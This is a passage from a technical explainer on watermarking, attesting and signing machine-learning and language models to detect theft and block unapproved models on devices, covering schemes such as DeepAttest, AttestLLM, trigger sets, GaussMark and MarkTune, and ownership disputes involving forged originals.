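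An expert also has to know when the owner chose the key. Riaño and colleagues let a false claimant inspect an unmarked model and then choose neurons and signature bits to fit it, and all 32 bits matched. They therefore require the owner to register a cryptographic hash of the key and the marked copy with a timestamping service before releasing the model.

### Shielding the original away from home

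An owner who wants to use informed detection on outside hardware needs to protect the original there. One option is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the processor that shields its code and data from the rest of the device, including the operating system. The detector could run inside the enclave, and the original could stay encrypted everywhere else.

Oesch and colleagues point out that edge enclaves usually have little secure memory. This is less of a problem for a detector than for a translator, because the detector can decrypt one layer at a time and doesn't have to be fast. An average layer of OPT-2.7B takes up about 7 megabytes at 4 bits per weight. The bigger problem is that the device's owner can attack the hardware for as long as they like. Oesch and colleagues cite attacks that broke two well-known enclave designs by manipulating the processor's power management.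 Those attacks targeted specific products, but a company that puts its original model on every device is relying on nobody breaking any of the enclaves.

The company would also have to explain why the enclave protects the original and not the marked copy. If the enclave could run the whole translator, the model would be harder to steal. Huang and colleagues list systems that do this for language models, but say that phones still lack widely adopted software for it. An enclave that runs only an occasional check is easier to build, but a blind detector there needs much less storage and puts less at risk than an informed one.

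The other option is to leave the original with a trusted organisation that checks files for customers and marketplaces. The original is then in two places instead of thousands. Regazzoni and colleagues warn that involving a third party can be costly. The owner could run routine checks itself, so a third party is more useful when the people requesting a check don't trust the owner's answer.

Keeping the original in-house also carries some risk, because an employee or intruder could steal it. But deleting it would protect the translator company only a little. The company still needs the full-precision model to develop its next release, and anyone who stole that model could quantise it to get an unmarked translator. It makes more sense to store both models under the same protection.

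If the translator company later wants marketplaces to screen uploads, it can add a second watermark designed for blind detection and give the marketplaces only the key to that watermark. If that key leaks, a thief may be able to remove the second watermark, but the company can still look for the first watermark using its original model and private key.

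## Running the check on the device

Suppose a reseller buys a batch of the company's translators and replaces the translation model with another. If the new model translates badly or insults people, customers will blame the company whose name is on the case, so the company wants the device to refuse any model the company has not approved. The device may be offline when someone loads a model, so the detector has to run on the device itself, which is outside the company's control.

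The check aims to control what the device runs, not to prove theft, since the reseller may have obtained the new model legally. Huang and colleagues also distinguish authorisation, which happens before a model runs, from watermarking, which helps an owner after someone has copied a model. They describe authorisation on phones as underexplored.

A watermark for tracing stolen models should survive as many changes as possible, but a device should detect when someone has altered its model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) reviews watermarks designed to break when that happens. The two systems described below use sturdier watermarks but reject a model if even one bit is wrong.

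### DeepAttest

*DeepAttest*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, presented the first such system in 2019. It is designed for a hardware maker that wants its devices to run only the models it sells. The maker gives each device a fingerprint, a signature that it writes into the model before shipment.

To make the fingerprint, the maker draws a random code for each device, 31 bits long in the experiments. It also draws a secret projection matrix X, much like Uchida's, and a set of vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The fingerprint is

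f = Σ b_i u_i, where b_i is +1 if bit i of the code is 1 and −1 if it is 0

The maker then fine-tunes the finished model with an extra term in the loss:

L = L₀ + γ × (mean squared error between f and Xw)

Here w is the averaged weights of the marked layer. To read the code, the detector computes Xw and takes its inner product with each of the vectors. Suppose u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), u₂ is (−0.8, 0.6) and the code is 1, 0. The fingerprint is u₁ − u₂ = (1.4, 0.2). Its inner product with u₁ is 1 and with u₂ is −1, so the detector reads 1, 0.

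The maker stores the key in the enclave's secure memory, while the model stays in ordinary memory. A check has four steps:

1. The operating system triggers a check when a model starts, and again if it notices a change in the memory that holds the model. A secure timer triggers further checks, in case an attacker has tampered with the operating system's signals.
2. The device suspends the model and copies the marked weights into the enclave, one block at a time.
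3. The enclave computes the code from each block while another thread copies the next one.
4. If a bit is wrong, the enclave stops the check and aborts the model. If all the bits match, the model continues.

If each bit of an unmarked model had an even chance of matching, all 31 would match about once in two billion tries. Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the marked layers, and even small amounts produced wrong bits. Marking had little effect on accuracy, which went from 91.20% to 91.23% for VGG16, an image classifier, and from 85.83% to 85.75% for the smaller MobileNet.

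### Memory, time and coverage

The enclave on the Intel processors of the time had 128 megabytes of memory, while the weights of ResNet-101, a common image classifier, take up 189 megabytes. Chen and colleagues give these figures to explain why running a whole model inside the enclave is slow. The same figures mean that a full reference model for an informed check would not have fitted in the enclave's memory.

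Size alone doesn't rule out an informed check, though, because the enclave could load an encrypted reference in parts. It would need only the marked layers, which take up 28 of VGG16's 277 megabytes. But the enclave would have to copy about twice as much data as for a blind check, and copying already takes most of the checking time in the small models. The maker would also have to put unmarked weights on every device.

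With one check for every 100 images, DeepAttest added an average of 7.2% to the running time and 4.1% to the energy use on an Intel processor. On a graphics processor with its own enclave, the averages were 4.4% and 1.2%, but Chen and colleagues had to simulate this processor because none existed. In 2019, the realistic option for anyone using a graphics processor was to run the model on an ordinary one and the check in the Intel enclave, which caused a delay of 19.1% for VGG16 and 15.7% for MobileNet.

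The check slows large models less, because each image takes longer to process anyway. With everything on the Intel processor, the check slowed VGG16 by only 0.7%. Running the whole model inside the enclave instead made it about 12 times slower on average.

DeepAttest is fast partly because it checks only about a tenth of the weights. The device stores the weights in a shuffled order so an attacker can't tell which blocks of memory carry the mark. An attacker who replaces one block at random has a 90% chance of missing the marked ones, but for one who replaces 44 blocks, the chance is below 1%. The check will therefore usually catch a completely different model but can easily miss a small alteration.

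Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *TrustSeed*, that the mark can confirm whose model it is, but an attacker could change the unmarked weights without detection. DeepAttest relies on the operating system to notice such changes, but they point out that simple devices often lack this monitoring.

### AttestLLM

A language model has far more weights to check than VGG16. Phones and similar devices usually have Arm processors, and the secure memory in TrustZone, Arm's enclave technology, is typically only 10 to 32 megabytes. *AttestLLM* gets around this limit with a virtual machine that the rest of the device can't read. In the tests, the virtual machine had 512 megabytes of memory.

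The company starts by dividing the signature among the model's layers. Each layer gets 20 bits on average, but layers with high peak activations get fewer because changes to them do more harm. If three layers have peaks of 1, 2 and 4 and share 60 bits, they get about 34, 17 and 9 bits.

The company then runs 64 secret sentences through the model and records the activations that enter each layer. It adjusts the layer M′ and a projection matrix WM to minimise

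L = |WM(M′(A)) − B| + α‖M′ − M‖²

where A stands for the recorded activations, B for the layer's share of the signature and M for the original layer. The first term writes the signature into the layer's output, and the second keeps the weights close to their original values.

Before quantisation, the software can do this by ordinary training. Afterwards the weights are integers, so it has to use trial and error. It nudges a random selection of weights in one direction, measures the loss, and then does the same in the opposite direction. If the loss is 0.30 in the first direction and 0.26 in the second, it moves the weights in the second.

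A test on a 4-bit Llama 3 model with a billion parameters shows why both stages are useful:

| When the company adds the mark | Bits recovered | Layers with every bit correct | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation only | 97.19% | 87.5% | 59.58% |
| After quantisation only | 100% | 100% | 58.51% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 60.90% |

If the model is marked only before quantisation, two of the 16 layers fail the check, so the device would reject its own model. The differences in accuracy are less certain, because the paper's main results give this model 59.49% with both stages, not 60.90%.

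### Checking one layer at a time

The recorded activations let the enclave check any layer without running the layers before it. The enclave feeds the activations into the layer, projects the output and compares the result with the signature. Each time the model has generated 100 tokens, the enclave picks a few layers at random and copies them in. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it picks four of the 32. At 8 bits per weight, these four take up almost 900 megabytes, so they have to pass through the enclave one at a time. If any bit of a result differs from the signature, the device resets.

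*AttestLLM* reports tests on six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. The device was a board with an eight-core Arm processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Every layer of every marked model passed, and no layer of an unmarked model did. Marking changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2%.

The unmarked models matched between 56% and 81% of the bits, instead of the 50% expected by chance, probably because the company trains the projection matrix to fit the model, so the key is not independent of the model. A 20-bit match in a single layer is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unmarked models matched only half the bits. If each bit matches independently with a probability of 81%, an unmarked layer passes 1.5% of the time, and four such layers would all pass about once in 20 million rounds.

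Sampling gives an attacker who alters only part of the model a chance to escape. If the attacker changes t of the model's n layers and the enclave checks k of them in each round, the probability of escaping r rounds is

P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]^r

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the enclave checks four of them in each round. An attacker who changes four layers has a 61% chance of escaping one round and a 0.7% chance of escaping all ten rounds of a 1,000-fragment conversation. If the attacker changes only one layer, the chance of escaping all ten rounds rises to 31%.

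The formula assumes that an altered layer always fails, as happened in the tests. When the researchers fine-tuned four layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, those four failed, and when they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed. However, 85% of the bits in the fully fine-tuned model were still correct, compared with 68% in the unmarked version. An owner looking for stolen copies could treat 85% as a match, but the device has to treat it as a reason to stop.

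The checks made the 4-bit models 9.3% slower on average and the 8-bit models 8.3% slower, and raised their energy use by 7.3% and 7.0% respectively. The paper compares this overhead with that of running the whole model inside an enclave, which made the models five to eight times slower. It gives no measured comparison with DeepAttest.

That alternative has since become much faster. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran language models inside TrustZone on a similar board, using the board's neural network accelerator. The first word fragment took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, and after that the models were 1.3% to 4.9% slower. Their system protects a model from theft but doesn't stop a reseller from running a different model outside the enclave, so the company would still need a way to block unapproved models.

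### The key is now on the device

With a blind detector, the company does not have to ship the original model, but every device holds a key. The danger here is that an attacker will use the key to add the mark to another model and get that model approved, not that a thief will use it to remove the mark.

According to Chen and colleagues, an attacker who wants to forge a DeepAttest fingerprint needs to know the marking method, the secret matrices, the device's code and the memory addresses of the marked weights. The method is public and the device contains the rest. An attacker who obtains them can fine-tune an unapproved model with the same extra term that the maker used. The scheme is therefore only as secure as the enclave, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory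 from their guarantees because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

Without attacking the key, an attacker can try to show the enclave an approved model while running another. A timer can't prevent this, since the approved model passes every check. *AttestLLM* relies on a hypervisor, the software layer beneath the operating system, to confirm that the model in use is the one the enclave has checked. The company has to trust the hypervisor as well as the enclave.

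Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others. In DeepAttest, each device has its own code, but the matrices appear to be the same for all of them. If so, an attacker who extracts the matrices from one device can use them to read the code of a second, because the second device's marked weights are outside its enclave. Each device should therefore have its own matrices too.

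Separate keys also require separate models. Chen and colleagues marked each model by fine-tuning it for five passes through the training data, and doing this for thousands of translators would be slow and expensive. The company could instead use one key for each production batch, but then one broken enclave would compromise the whole batch.

The company can replace a leaked key. Chen and colleagues note that enclaves usually let the maker update their secure memory remotely. But the old fingerprint is in the weights, so the company also has to send each translator a newly marked model, which could be more than a gigabyte. A device that stays offline keeps accepting forgeries made with the old key.

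### Using a hash instead

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash. A device can store the hash of the approved model and compare it with the hash of whatever someone loads. Like blind detection, this check doesn't need the original model.

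The company can also approve new models by signing them, without sending each device a new hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

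The private key never leaves the company, which makes this check safer than a watermark. An attacker who takes a translator apart finds only a public key, which can't be used to approve another model. The attacker could still replace the public key or disable the check on that translator, so the device has to protect both from tampering. But it doesn't have to keep anything secret, and breaking one translator doesn't help the attacker break another.

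A hash alone is no use if the attacker can change the software that checks it. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which builds hash checks into Android apps. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to an app's start-up and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. But the check runs inside the app, where someone who controls the phone can modify it. Oesch and colleagues likewise warn that a hash reported by an untrusted application proves little.

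The device can hash a whole language model while loading it. Wang and colleagues' board reads about 2 gigabytes per second from storage, so loading an 8-gigabyte model takes at least four seconds. Decrypting the model takes 0.9 seconds. If hashing is about as fast as decryption, checking every weight would add roughly another second.

Repeating this after every 100 word fragments would be too slow, but the device can store a separate hash for each layer and check a few layers at random, as *AttestLLM* does. The chances of escape are then the same as with *AttestLLM*, except that a hash also catches changes too small to flip a signature bit. The hashes for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B take up little more than a kilobyte, whereas the recorded activations that *AttestLLM* needs would take up over 300 megabytes for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, given 64 sentences of 20 word fragments each and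 a 16-bit number for every activation.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) hashes between one and five layers of an image classifier while the classifier runs. In the paper's tests, it caught every attack, raised no false alarms and took less than 1% of the running time. But it is not a cryptographic check. Each hash has only 8 bits, so an attacker who changes several weights in a checked layer has a 1 in 256 chance of escaping detection. It also hashes only the layers where flipping a few bits would do the most damage, so it would miss fine-tuning confined to the other layers.

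### When a hash is not enough

If the device is online, the company can check how the model behaves and keep the reference on its own server. In *TrustSeed*, the server sends the enclave a random word fragment and a secret seed. The enclave uses the seed to alter several hundred weights temporarily, and the device runs the altered model once. The enclave then hashes the last layer's activations and the output probabilities. The server does the same with its own copy and compares the two hashes. The alterations change each time, so an attacker can't compute the hashes in advance.

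The check took as little as 1/127 of the time needed to hash a whole model, but it is less thorough. In one test, Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of a single random weight, and the check detected the change only about 70% of the time. With seven such flips, it detected the change every time. The server and the device must also compute exactly the same numbers, which is not guaranteed if they use different processors.

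A hash also fails if the weights are supposed to change. Gao and colleagues mention harmless edits to a model file, such as a changed comment, which a device can ignore by hashing only the weights. Oesch and colleagues' defence is harder to accommodate because it rearranges the weights at every start, which changes the hash. *AttestLLM* should handle a rearrangement inside a layer better, because it checks the layer's output, which stays the same apart from rounding.

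A watermark could also allow a device to adapt its model to its user, if the mark survives fine-tuning and the detector accepts a few wrong bits. DeepAttest and AttestLLM accept no wrong bits, so they don't allow this adaptation. Accepting a few would also let some malicious changes through. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme meant to accept pruning but flag a hidden backdoor, and they note that it is difficult to tune.

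Any of these checks can also stop a device that nobody has attacked. A memory fault that changes one bit of the model is enough to make a hash check fail. Oesch and colleagues point out that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. Javaheripi and Koushanfar suggest reloading the correct weights after a failed check, which would suit a translation device better than shutting it down permanently.

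The translator company ships a fixed model, so it should sign the model's hash and have the device check it at every start. The company still needs its watermark to recognise stolen copies elsewhere, because a thief can change a file's hash by altering a single weight.

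## Checking a copy whose weights cannot be read

Suppose the thief sells the stolen model inside a phone app that encrypts its weights, or uses it to offer translations through a website. The engineer can only type in sentences and read the translations. EmMark's detector fails because it subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, and the company has only the original. Uchida's scheme and LineageMark don't use the original, but they also fail because they read the suspect's weights. Staining with a detector neuron fails for the same reason, unless the owner has set up the neuron to trigger an answer the engineer can see.

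A model's weights are easier to read in an app than on a website, which never sends them to anyone. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered 19 of 21 encrypted models from Android apps by tracing what the apps did as they ran. They still consider white-box checks impractical for stolen models, because a thief can encrypt a model again before selling it.

### Teaching the model secret answers

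The owner can put the mark in the model's answers instead. Most trigger sets follow the method that Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, developed for image classifiers:

1. Collect 100 abstract images that have nothing to do with the model's task.
2. Draw a class at random for each image. One of the abstract images got the label "automobile".
3. Train the model on its usual photographs, adding two of the abstract images to each batch.
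4. To check a suspect model, send it the abstract images and count the answers that match the labels.

The method works because a large network can memorise 100 arbitrary answers and stay about as accurate at its real task. On CIFAR-10, the marked classifier gave all 100 secret answers and was right on 93.81% of ordinary test images, compared with 93.42% for an unmarked one. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the marked classifier was right on 73.67% of test images and the unmarked one on 74.01%.

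An owner can also add the trigger set to a finished model, but Adi and colleagues found that this mark is weaker. They fine-tuned the marked models in four ways, with as much data and training as the models originally had. Models that had learned the triggers from the start kept most of the secret answers, but those that had learned them later lost many on CIFAR-100 when the attack replaced the output layer and retrained the whole network. A model marked from the start of training has no unmarked original, so the owner has to choose between keeping an original and having a sturdier trigger set.

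Every check also reveals the triggers it uses. Whoever runs the suspect model can record the strange images and train the model to answer them differently. Because the images and labels are random, seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone guess the others, so an owner with 100 could send 20 and keep 80 for later.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose the engineer sends 20 triggers to an unrelated model with ten classes. If the owner drew the labels at random, each answer matches with probability 0.1. The model should match two on average, and the probability of at least k matches is

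P = Σ C(20, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(20−i), summed over i from k to 20

| Matches required out of 20 | Probability for an unrelated model |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 15 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ |

Ten matches are convincing if the owner has one trigger set. If the owner gave each of 10,000 customers a different set and tried them all, an unrelated model would reach ten matches on at least one set about 7% of the time, so the owner should require more matches.

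The formula assumes that the matches are independent, and they are because the owner drew the labels at random. The model's own answers can be related. An unrelated classifier might call every abstract image a bird, but each of the owner's labels still has a one in ten chance of being "bird", whatever the other labels are. If the owner had labelled all 20 images "bird", this classifier would match every one, and the figure of 10⁻²⁰ would be meaningless.

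Even with random labels, the probability of matching by chance is calculated over all possible draws, so a particular set may be easier to match. If six of the 20 labels are "bird", every classifier that habitually answers "bird" to such images gets at least six matches. The owner should therefore try the set on some unmarked models before relying on it. In tests by Adi and colleagues, unmarked classifiers matched 7 of 100 labels when there were ten classes and 1 of 100 when there were a hundred, close to the expected 10 and 1.

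The translator company could pair each of several secret sentences with an unrelated sentence as its planned translation. An independently built translator would almost never produce even one of these translations by accident, so a few matches would be enough to identify a copy. The harder part is probably choosing sentences that a thief's software won't reject as nonsense.

### Marking a model that is already in an app

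A trigger set normally requires training, and many app developers have neither the expertise nor the tools to mark a model. THEMIS lets an app store do it for them. The tool works on models in TFLite, a format in which phones can run a model but not train it:

1. It takes the app apart and extracts the model.
2. It uses the published description of the file format to rebuild the model in a form that software can edit.
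3. It calculates new weights for the last layer, so that images with a small stamp in them get a chosen wrong answer.
4. It puts the marked model back and reassembles the app.

The third step works without training. For each stamped image, the last layer multiplies its inputs T by its weights W and adds a constant b, which gives a score for every class. The tool swaps two of these scores. If a stamped stop sign gets 6 for "stop" and 1 for "bumpy road", the target becomes 1 and 6. The tool then solves for the weights that come closest to producing the swapped scores S′:

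W′ = T⁺(S′ − b)

where T⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. For an app that recognises banknotes, this step took 13 seconds, compared with 849 and 994 seconds for two older methods that search for suitable weights.

The calculation needs images like those the model learned from, and an app store doesn't have the developer's training data. If the app includes a list of its classes, the store can look for suitable images online. Otherwise the tool builds a substitute collection from AI-generated pictures and labels them with the model's own answers. Huang and colleagues tested three network designs on four collections of images:

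| Images available to the store | Stamped images that got the planned answer | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 90% | 3.5 to 12.8 (average 8.1) |
| A tenth of the training images | 87% to 95% | 1.9 to 6.7 (average 4.3) |
| All the training images | 93% to 99% | 0.1 to 0.9 (average 0.4) |

The mark barely reduces accuracy if the store has plenty of data, but this is the least likely case for an outside party. One of the apps marked without any class list recognises skin cancer, and losing several points of accuracy there would be a serious sacrifice for protection against copying. The planned wrong answer is also a concern, because the app would report a melanoma in a stamped image as a different kind of growth.

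To recognise a stolen copy, the store sends stamped images and reports a match if at least 40% get the planned answer. The stamped images can share an answer, so their results aren't independent and the formula for random labels doesn't apply. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold by testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models. All the unmarked models stayed well below it, but with only 100 of them tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

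They also ran the tool on 403 real apps from Google Play and succeeded with 327, or 81%. They counted an app as a success if it still worked and gave the planned answer to stamped inputs, so this figure doesn't measure how accurate the apps remained. Some attempts failed because the app detected that it had been repackaged, and others because the tool couldn't decrypt the model. An app store could avoid the repackaging problem with the developer's cooperation.

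The robustness tests covered only attackers who train a new model on the marked model's answers. Huang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or pruning because the app format is read-only. But their tool converts such a model into an editable one, and a determined thief could do the same.

### Changing the app around the model

A thief who can't remove a trigger from the model may still be able to stop the trigger from working. Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey of mobile AI describes how an attacker can extract a model, alter it and reassemble the app. The app also contains software that collects and prepares the model's input, for example by resizing a picture, and software that turns the model's output into something the user sees.

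Whoever repackages the model also controls these other layers. Resizing or smoothing a picture could blur a small stamp, and a spelling corrector could change the unusual phrase meant to trigger a strange translation. If an app accepts only live camera pictures, the engineer would have to print the triggers and photograph them. This might still work, since the survey describes an attack that used triggers on real traffic signs.

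Changing the output can weaken the evidence without changing the model. Suppose the thief's app sorts the model's ten classes into two groups of five and shows only the group. An unrelated model then matches each trigger with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. At least 15 matches out of 20 would occur by chance 2% of the time, so the engineer has to recalculate the threshold for the answers the app shows.

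### A separate mark for each customer

A single trigger set, like any mark that all customers share, can't show who leaked the model, and training a separate model for each customer would be expensive. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trains only two models and combines their parts.

They add a set of branches to a base model, one for each bit of the customer's signature. Each branch is a pair of small matrices that adjusts the base weights W₀, a technique known as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The combined weights are

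W = W₀ + Σ ω_i B_i A, summed over all branches

where all the branches share A, each has its own B_i, and a small routing network sets the proportions ω_i. For ordinary inputs the router mixes the branches in whatever way helps the task. For the secret trigger of branch 3, it sends everything to branch 3.

One of the two models has only clean branches. In the other, the marked model, every branch gives a planned answer to its own trigger. During training, an extra term in the loss penalises differences between each marked branch and its clean counterpart on ordinary inputs, so that the owner can swap them without harming the model. To produce a copy with the signature 1, 0, 1, the owner takes the first and third branches from the marked model and the second from the clean one, with no further training.

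The engineer reads the signature by sending all the triggers and noting which ones produce the planned answer. With 28 branches, the owner can make 2²⁸ different copies, or more than 268 million. Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% correct identification in tests on six base models, covering image classification, image generation and text generation. They also entangle the branches with the base weights, so a customer can't simply delete the branches.

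However, the company shouldn't use all 268 million signatures. An unmarked model gives no planned answers, so its signature is 28 0s, and a customer whose signature has only one or two 1s could be accused by coincidence. If every signature has exactly 14 1s, there are still 40 million to choose from. If matches are independent, the probability that an unrelated ten-class model would produce a particular customer's signature is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

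Customers who work together are a bigger risk. If two of them separate the branches from the base weights, they can compare their copies and assemble a third with some branches from each. The third copy's signature might match an innocent customer's. The company could reduce this risk by using codes designed to withstand collusion, like those in DeepMarks.

### Recognising the model from ordinary text

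Triggers need access to the suspect model, and they look unusual. GaussMark avoids both problems because its detector can use any text the model has written, including text the thief has published. To test it, the detector computes a gradient at the original weights θ, not at the watermarked weights θ + ξ, where ξ is the key.

Block and colleagues use the original because their test approximates a comparison between the two models. For small changes to the weights,

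log p(y; θ + ξ) − log p(y; θ) ≈ ⟨ξ, g⟩

where y is the text and g is the gradient of log p(y; θ) at the original weights. The left side measures how much more probable the text is under the marked copy than under the original. Suppose a model had only two marked weights, with ξ = (0.1, −0.1) and g = (30, −10). The inner product is 3 + 1 = 4, so the text is about e⁴, or 55, times more probable under the marked copy.

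A long or surprising text tends to have a longer gradient, so no fixed threshold works for the raw inner product. The detector divides it by σ‖g‖ to correct for this. With σ = 0.1, σ‖g‖ is about 3.16 and the score ψ is 1.26, well below the 2.33 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. A real model has millions of marked weights, so the evidence can add up across them.

Computing the gradient from the marked copy instead of the original would undermine the statistical guarantee. The score follows the standard normal distribution only if the key is independent of the gradient. The marked weights contain the key, so a gradient computed from them depends on it, even when a person wrote the text. A model closely related to the original that the owner produced without the key would keep the false positive rate correct, though it would probably detect the watermark less often.

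Block and colleagues call GaussMark white-box because its detector needs a language model's weights, but those weights are the owner's, not the suspect's.

### The mixture-of-experts watermark

GaussMark changes a layer that processes every token. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* affects only some tokens because it relies on the routers in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few experts.

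The owner uses a secret seed to choose a quarter of the vocabulary, known as the green list, and one expert in each of three late layers. Training then changes only these three experts, so that they favour green tokens. Like GaussMark's, this mark needs no triggers, since any long enough text will pass through the chosen experts many times.

The detector has to find out where that happened. It runs the suspicious text through the marked copy and records which tokens the router sends to the chosen experts. At these positions, it counts how often the next token is green and calls the total H. It then runs the text through the original to find the probability μ_t of a green token at each position t, and computes

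Z = (H − Σμ_t) / √(Σμ_t(1 − μ_t))

If there are 100 such positions and the original would choose a green token 25% of the time at each, the expected count is 25 and the standard deviation is 4.3. A text with 40 green tokens therefore scores about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected count. Using the original's probabilities as the baseline prevents a text from looking suspicious merely because its most predictable words are on the green list.

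This detector needs the marked copy, the original and the seed, which is even more than GaussMark's detector needs. The original also has to stay private, because anyone who had it could compare its weights with the marked copy's and find the three experts.

Tokens in a text depend on one another, so *WoE Wrote It?* doesn't convert Z into a probability. It sets the threshold using innocent text from four sources: people, the original model, another company's model and a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the original. A threshold based only on the original's text was too low and flagged 4.7% of human text in one test, instead of the intended 1%.

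Across eight models, the detector recognised an average of 92.5% of marked texts about 300 tokens long, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Accuracy on general tests fell by 0.4 points and perplexity rose by 14%. Only about half the texts were recognisable after 100 tokens. The detection rate fell to between 35% and 57%, depending on the model, when another model paraphrased the text.

*WoE Wrote It?* compared its method with GaussMark on two models. Its method detected 91.6% and 95.3% of texts, while GaussMark detected 86.3% and 88.1% and raised perplexity about two to three times as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GaussMark, which Block and colleagues designed for ordinary models. *WoE Wrote It?* adapted it by adding noise to every expert in a layer.

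### Current detection rates

Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, improve GaussMark by training the model to make its mark easier to detect. They begin with a weaker dose of the usual noise. The model then writes text and receives a higher reward for text with a higher score ψ, while a second term in the objective keeps it good at predicting human writing. The table shows how many 200-token texts the detectors recognised at a false positive rate of 1%, without knowing the prompts:

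| Model and task | GaussMark | MarkTune |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, continuing news articles | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, answering questions | 73.4% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, continuing news articles | 71.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, answering questions | 62.2% | 93.0% |

Text quality with MarkTune was about the same as with GaussMark or slightly better. On news articles, Qwen3-4B had a perplexity of 4.92 without a mark, 5.16 with GaussMark and 5.04 with MarkTune. The MarkTune mark was fairly durable. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector still recognised 73% of Qwen3-4B's texts. It recognised about 85% after software had translated them into French and back, but only about 25% after heavy paraphrasing.

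Zhao and colleagues state that detection needs the text, the key and a fixed copy of the original. The owner has to save that copy because MarkTune's extra training changes the weights further, so subtracting the key no longer recovers the original.

The training also means that each individual mark takes a lot of computing time. Training took about eight hours on four high-end graphics processors for Qwen3-4B and 13.5 hours for Llama 2 7B. A company with thousands of customers would have to repeat it for every key, whereas with GaussMark it would only have to add fresh noise.

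A false positive rate of 1% for a single text is far too high for an accusation of theft, but the engineer can collect more text. The engineer can add the gradients of all the texts before computing ψ, which gives one score that still follows the standard normal distribution if the texts are unrelated to the key. If each text alone would score 4, and the gradients have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, four texts together score 8. The engineer could require a score of 6, which a collection unrelated to the key exceeds about once in a billion checks.

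Translations are difficult for all these methods. A text watermark influences choices between plausible words, and the sentence being translated leaves few such choices. Block and colleagues found that their mark was harder to detect in Phi-3.5-Mini, whose output is more predictable than that of the other two models they tested. The engineer may therefore need much more than 200 tokens. Translation software also often chooses the most probable word at each step. In *WoE Wrote It?*, innocent text generated this way exceeded the threshold up to 5.5% of the time, so the company would have to set its threshold using text of the same kind.

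Even a very high score shows only that the text carries the company's mark. A competitor could have produced the text with a legally bought translator, or with a new model trained on such a translator's output. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector recognised about 80% of texts by models trained in this way, although those models contained none of the marked weights. Before accusing the competitor of copying the model itself, the company would need other evidence, such as from reading the competitor's weights.

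## Proving ownership to a third party

Suppose the translator company obtains the competitor's weights, and EmMark's detector recovers every bit of the signature. This convinces the engineer, who remembers the original, unmarked model. A judge has only the disputed model, a file that the company calls its original, and a key that nobody outside the company has seen. The competitor can also present a file it calls its original and a key of its own. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja, in *Digital Image Watermarking*, warn that even a watermark nobody can erase does not necessarily establish ownership.

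The false positive rate is less reassuring here too, because it measures how often a match happens by accident, and a dishonest claimant can search for one on purpose.

### Forging an original

Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998) showed in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* that watermarks alone sometimes can't settle who owns a picture. Adelsbach and Sadeghi explain in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* how such disputes were supposed to work. Each side shows the judge its original, and the judge looks for each side's watermark in the other's original. A cheat has to make a false original from the marked copy, so the false original should contain the owner's mark, while the real original should not contain the cheat's.

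The attack makes the cheat's mark appear in the real original after all. In the four-weight example of EmMark's subtraction, a rival who has only the marked copy can invent a signature and subtract it:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's original | 5 | −3 | 6 | −4 |
| Company's signature | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Marked copy | 6 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| Rival's signature | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
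| Rival's "original" | 5 | −5 | 6 | −2 |

Subtracting the rival's "original" from the marked copy gives exactly the rival's signature, so both sides can show their mark in the disputed model.

The judge then compares the two originals. Suppose the detector multiplies each difference by the matching signature bit and adds up the results. The disputed model scores 4 for either side. The rival's original minus the company's is (0, −2, 0, +2), which scores 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 with the company's signature. The company's original minus the rival's is (0, +2, 0, −2), which also scores 4 with the rival's signature. Each side's mark appears as strongly in the other's original as in the disputed model, so the judge can't tell who is lying.

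In this example, EmMark's detector would find neither mark in the other side's original, because it accepts only differences of exactly one step and both sides used the same four weights. In a real model, the rival doesn't know which weights the company used and would almost certainly choose others. At the rival's weights, the company's original is identical to the marked copy, so the detector would find the rival's complete signature in it.

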